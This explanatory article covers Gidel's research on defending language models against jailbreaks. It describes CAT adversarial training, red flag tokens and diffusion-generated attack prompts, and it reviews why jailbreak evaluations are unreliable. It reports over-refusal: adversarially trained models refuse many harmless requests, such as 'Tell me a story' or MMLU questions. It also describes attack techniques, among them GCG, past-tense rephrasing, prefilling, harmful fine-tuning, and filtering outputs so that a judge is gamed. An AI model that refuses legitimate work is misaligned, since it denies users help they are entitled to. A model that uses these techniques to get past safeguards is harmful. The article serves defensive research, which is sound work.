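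The models became less useful. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, but their conversational performance fell more, especially for Zephyr-7B and Gemma. The model that R2D2's developers had trained, which was the same size and family as Zephyr-7B, answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It had learned to refuse commands of the kind found in its training data, including "Tell me a story", but answered the same request when it was phrased more politely. CAT reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions to the models in chat format, the original Zephyr-7B refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 model refused 308.

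The attacks during training were essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the CAPO loss but without attacks, GCG's success rate changed by no more than 2.5 points. One attack step worked about as well as ten, at least on Gemma against GCG. This differs from Madry's result for images, and using one step would further reduce the compute needed for training. The allowed distance ε mattered more than the number of steps, and larger values generally made models more robust but less useful.

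These experiments did not explain why training on embeddings protects models against hostile text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous LLM Adversarial Training via In-context Learning Theory*, an ICLR 2026 paper, gives the first theoretical analysis of this effect. It covers linear transformers, a simplified version of the networks behind LLMs.

All of this concerns attackers who can only send text to a model. In its papers that are mainly about attacks, the group found that someone with full access to an openly released model can undo its safety training.

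### Red flag tokens

Training a model to refuse harmful requests teaches it to replace its whole answer with a different one. This changes the probabilities of many ordinary words, which can make the model worse at other tasks, and the refusals are often brittle. In *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025), Gidel's group instead trained models to mark their harmful output.

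They added one new token, the red flag, to the model's vocabulary. An LLM writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. They trained the model to give the red flag a high probability whenever harmful text has begun or is about to begin, at any point in the answer. Another loss term penalizes differences between the new model's predictions and the original's, including predictions after a flag, so the ordinary text stays almost the same. The company that runs the model can, for instance, withhold the answer when the flag's probability passes a threshold.

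This has practical advantages over training a model to refuse. The company can raise or lower the threshold, without retraining, to balance missed harmful answers against false alarms. Researchers can test the defence by checking for one token, instead of having a human or an LLM judge decide whether a written answer is harmful. The company also doesn't need to run a second model as a classifier. Given suitable examples in the prompt, the model can also reconsider its answer after flagging it, then steer away from the harmful content or continue if the flag was a false alarm.

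The group tested small models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The flag caught nearly all harmful answers when the attacker sampled many answers or supplied the beginning of the answer, and the models kept nearly all their usefulness. The flag still worked at the end of conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, although the training examples were short. When both methods left the Llama model about equally useful, CAT did significantly worse than the flag against attacks that supply the beginning of the answer.

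The position of the flag mattered. Neel Jain and colleagues had earlier trained a model to begin each answer with a token for "refuse" or "respond". A version of the red flag model with the flag in a fixed position did almost as well against most attacks, but much worse after a simulated customer had retrained it on harmful data. This is a realistic risk because some companies let customers retrain their models through an online service. The red flag researchers stored their training in a LoRA module, a small set of extra weights that a company can add back after the customer's retraining. Adding it back restored much of the protection, and adding a CAT module as well gave more.

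The flag does little against someone who runs the model privately, who can simply ignore it. Attackers with access to the weights could also suppress it on some of the models. The paper therefore recommends the flag as one safeguard among several. It also warns that an operator could use the same technique for censorship, because the model learns to flag whatever is labeled harmful in its training data.

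### What still gets through

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (February 2026), Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues examined where CAT and its successors still fail. The five authors, all at the Technical University of Munich, include Günnemann and Schwinn but not Gidel.

They point out that a model may refuse an optimized attack yet answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. Adversarial training covers inputs close to each request in the training data, but a few hundred requests can't represent all the ways people phrase things. Training on stronger attacks against the same requests does not help with this. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) had combined text and embedding attacks in training in *MixAT*, which has the same gap.

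Hu and colleagues looked for the missing phrasings with a diffusion LLM, which fills in text in any order instead of from left to right. It can take a harmful answer and produce prompts that would naturally lead to that answer. They generated 1,000 prompts for each type of harmful request, kept the 16 most effective, and ran a slightly modified CAT on them. The table compares this method, DAT, with earlier ones. The last column is the share of safe but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

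| Model | Training | GCG | Diffusion-written prompts | Any of five attacks | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | original | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| | CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| | MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| | DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | original | 92% | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| | CAT | 9% | 92% | 93% | 54% |
| | MixAT | 5% | 75% | 75% | 39% |
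| | DAT | 5% | 14% | 18% | 46% |

CAT still stops nearly all GCG attacks, as it did in 2024, but natural-sounding prompts get past it about nine times in ten. Embedding attacks are still needed, though. When Llama 3 was trained on the diffusion-written prompts alone, it resisted other prompts of that kind, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time.

Hu and colleagues also proved that if the diffusion model's prompts are distributed much like real ones, a low average loss on them guarantees a fairly low loss on real ones. Nobody knows how closely the two distributions match. DAT's largest gain was against prompts from the generator that supplied its training data, although the harmful requests came from a different test set. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how DAT would handle phrasings the generator doesn't produce. Even with DAT,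 at least one of the five attacks succeeded on 18% of harmful requests for Qwen2.5 and 36% for Llama 3. Both models also answered fewer than half of the safe requests that sounded dangerous.

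## Published positions on AI safety research

Gidel's papers on defences depend on measured attack success rates. In early 2025 he co-wrote two position papers on why such measurements are often unreliable. He is the last of seven authors on the first and the fourth of six on the second. Xhonneux, Schwinn and Günnemann also co-wrote both.

### The case for simpler objectives

The first paper, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (February 2025), starts with the history of image classifiers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues recount that researchers spent a decade proposing defences against adversarial examples, and later tests broke most of them. Attacks tailored to particular defences defeated more than 50 that had appeared at leading conferences. Often the attack that broke a defence already existed when the defence was published.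 Some defences only hid the weakness, for example by adding a step with no usable gradient, which made gradient-based attacks fail. Replacing that step with a smooth approximation often made the attacks work again.

These mistakes are easy to make because robustness is about the worst case. Let C(x) be the set of altered inputs an attacker may use in place of x, and let d measure how much two outputs differ. The quantity of interest is

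δ*(x) = max over x′ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x′)).

An attack gives only a lower bound on δ*, since a better attack might do more damage. A certificate gives an upper bound, but certification methods don't scale to LLMs. So when an attack on an LLM fails, researchers can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

The failures of past defences are well documented, but their cause is less clear. Schwinn and colleagues largely blame researchers for chasing benchmark numbers without testing rigorously. However, adversarial robustness in image classification is still largely unsolved, even though the field had a clear definition of success, fixed limits on the attacker and eventually public leaderboards. Better tests would have exposed weak defences sooner, but they might not have helped researchers build effective ones.

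The second premise is that LLM research may repeat this history, for several reasons:

- **Unclear goals.** Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a safety failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models do it even without an attack. A combined score then treats a design choice as a vulnerability.
- **Weak automated attacks.** People still found better jailbreaks than programs did. An attacker with no limits can always fool an image classifier, simply by swapping in another picture, so a defence that survives such an attack reveals a faulty test. LLM researchers lack this check because even unlimited automated attacks often failed.
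- **Closed models.** In 2023 researchers found that attacks developed on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones. Some commercial models later resisted them, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had added a filter.
- **Cost.** Attacking an LLM takes so much computation that Schwinn and colleagues expected fewer outsiders to retest published defences.

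The points about unclear goals and closed models are convincing. The claim about automated attacks is partly out of date, since the diffusion-written prompts that Hu and colleagues tested in 2026 broke undefended models almost every time. But those prompts also usually got past CAT, which GCG rarely did, and this supports the underlying worry. The prediction about cost is the least certain. The paper cites two studies from 2024 in which simple changes to existing attacks broke seemingly robust LLM defences.

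Schwinn and colleagues propose that researchers isolate smaller problems with clear measures of success. For example, a test could measure only whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. Another test would train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists, so they could attribute any failure to find one to the attack. This test is less informative about the safety of ordinary models, because searching for a hidden trigger may require different abilities from persuading a model to help with a crime.

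The paper also recommends open models, shared leaderboards and special research access to commercial models, with versions that stay unchanged for a guaranteed period. Universities have less computing power than companies but no product to protect. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that academics can contribute more through reliable findings than by breaking the newest commercial model. They promised to assess their own arguments a year or more after publication and invited critics to take part.

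### Where the noise comes from

The second paper, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, March 2025), supports the complaint with measurements. It examines safety testing from the choice of prompts to the final verdict.

**Datasets.** Common collections contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use a fraction of them. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

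1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 prompts and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 40% to 60%. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 3 points. It accounts only for chance in which prompts were selected for the test. Real users may write quite different prompts, which adds uncertainty.

One of the paper's examples of a small test is the study that introduced CAT, which four of the paper's six authors co-wrote. That study used 40 harmful requests, so a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Its largest effects are still clear, such as the fall in GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B. But on Gemma, GCG succeeded on two requests with CAT and seven with CAPO, too few to show that CAT protects better.

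Larger organizations have the same problem when they rely on public data. OpenAI researchers had reported that the company's o1 model was harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests than leading models. Beyer and colleagues compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 harmless prompts, which o1 answered appropriately 92.8% of the time and Claude 88.8%. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's larger internal tests did support its claim. Their 12% figure is approximate, because they read the counts off a chart and treated the results as independent although both models answered the same prompts.

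The prompts are also mostly short, repetitive requests in English, without follow-up questions. This may be one reason simple tricks, such as putting a request in the past tense, worked on models that had done well in tests. The paper recommends larger and more realistic datasets, limited to content that nearly all developers prohibit. It also recommends that researchers use whole datasets and report uncertainty.

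With its usual settings, GCG needs about 256,000 forward passes through a model for each prompt. Attacking one model on 1,000 prompts would take about 256 million passes, more than R2D2's entire training required. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets let academics try ideas quickly and are enough when the effect is large.

Small programming details can greatly change the success rate of automated attacks. GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen opening, such as "Sure, here is". Llama 2 begins every answer with a whitespace token. If the programmer leaves out this token, GCG must also overcome the model's strong tendency to produce it. On 100 prompts, GCG succeeded 91% of the time with the token and 63% without it.

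Beyer and colleagues then ran GCG on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The reference setup used Meta's recommended message format and a strict filter against token sequences no user could type. Each of the other setups changed one detail.

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference | 77% |
| Message format from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
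| Filter from GCG's own software | 78% |
| Unusual characters allowed | 73% |
| Model's weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message (the standing instructions before a conversation) | 47% |

These rates also come from 100 prompts each, so gaps of a few points may be noise. The drop without a system message and the whitespace effect are too large to be noise.

The choice of target phrase creates another bias. Nearly all targets in common datasets begin with "Sure, here", so a model looks more robust than it is if it normally begins its answers differently or learned during safety training to avoid this phrase. Beyer and colleagues measured how likely 25 models were to start a harmless blog post this way, and several safety-trained models, including a CAT model, assigned the phrase a very low probability. This could explain some of CAT's success against GCG, but probably not all of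 its protection, because on Zephyr-7B CAT also worked well against PAIR, which relies much less on a fixed phrase.

The paper recommends comparing attacks that use the same amount of computation or reach the same success rate. It also recommends that evaluations of defences include results on harmless requests.

**Response generation.** Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Chatbots usually sample from the probabilities instead, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, someone who samples 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99^100), even though the greedy answer may well be safe. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend judging several sampled answers per prompt.

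Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. Attacks that try many prompts therefore look stronger than they are. The paper recommends that researchers report these attacks separately from single-attempt attacks and check apparent successes by hand.

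An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether another model's answer is harmful. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, from the HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks, on 5.27 million answers from 10 attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT has a stricter definition of a successful jailbreak and gave lower success rates. The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge can change how models rank and which defence looks best. The study had no human verdicts to compare with, so it doesn't show which judge is more accurate.

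In the comparison between o1 and Claude, an LLM judge rated 87.5% of o1's answers to 313 harmful prompts safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Human graders rated 92% and 90% safe, which is no clear difference. Compared with the human graders, the LLM judge was harsher on Claude than on o1. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from more than one judge and checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence.

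### Simple targets and real harms

The first paper recommends narrower tests, while the second recommends prompts closer to real use, with longer conversations and more languages. Both recommendations make sense if the tests have different purposes. A narrow test can show which attack algorithm searches best, but measuring how a chatbot will behave with the public requires a broad one.

Rando, Zhang and two colleagues from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind draw this distinction more explicitly in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), asking that each paper state whether it studies a real security problem or aims at scientific understanding. They reached similar conclusions independently in the same month. They examine six areas, including jailbreaks, attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions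 in material that a model reads. They consider it valuable to show that a widely used model can give dangerous answers, even without a precise definition of harm. They think scientific work should concentrate on formal problems where progress is measurable.

They are more pessimistic than Schwinn and colleagues, and warn that another decade of research may produce little. Even the field's standard simple problem, small changes to images, remains unsolved. They think researchers who can't solve such problems have little hope of solving harder ones. They also point out a flaw in using LLM judges that more data wouldn't fix. A developer could use the judge as a filter and block every answer it labels harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful answers.

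Critics of simple targets argue that researchers may solve the substitute problem and miss the real danger, an objection Schwinn and colleagues discuss at length. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when someone changed the colours or simulated bad weather. People discovered the past-tense trick by experimenting with real models, and a test limited to slurs or hidden keys would not have revealed it. Tests of a single model also leave out the input and output filters and user monitoring that real attackers face.

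Schwinn and colleagues reply that narrow tests should complement realistic ones. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats a good score on a narrow test as evidence that a product is safe. Tim Beyer's group in Munich has since released *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a shared toolbox with 12 attacks, along with a companion package that implements 13 judges.

### Public engagement and views on AI risk

On 16 April 2025 Gidel gave an hour-long talk, "Adversarial Training for LLMs' Safety Robustness", at a workshop in Berkeley organized by the Simons Institute and IVADO. The programme, IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, describes its focus as keeping a superintelligent system safe. The talk's title suggests that Gidel discussed the methods in his 2024 paper with Xhonneux. In IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), participants mentioned the talk, together with Siva Reddy's on jailbreaks, as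 showing why developers should test models systematically against attacks. Recordings of the workshop are online.

Gidel also belongs to an IVADO research group on AI safety. IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI* lists him on two of its projects, one with Aaron Courville on evaluating biases in LLMs, and one with Courville, Reddy and Chris Pal on vulnerabilities in web agents, which are LLMs that act on websites. Both projects belong to the programme's work on short-term harms. The group's description also mentions a growing risk of catastrophic harm, but attributes this concern to "several researchers" without naming Gidel.

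Gidel's connection with LawZero is less clear. Yoshua Bengio founded this nonprofit in June 2025 and leads its scientific work. According to LawZero's *Research*, its main project is "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand and predict the world without having goals of its own. LawZero hopes to use it to oversee AI agents. LawZero's page on Gidel lists his university post and other affiliations but no title or duties at LawZero. Its page on Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has the same form, so Gidel is probably an outside affiliate rather than an employee. He is not an author of any of the papers on LawZero's research page.

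Gidel does not appear to have given interviews or signed statements on catastrophic risk, regulation or a pause in AI development, although he may have commented in less prominent places. His paper with Schwinn explicitly avoids taking a political position on the risks of LLMs or criticizing industry. It does conclude that technical methods alone seem unlikely to solve the robustness problem completely. It therefore aims to make people aware of the models' limits, so that nobody deploys them irresponsibly in critical applications.
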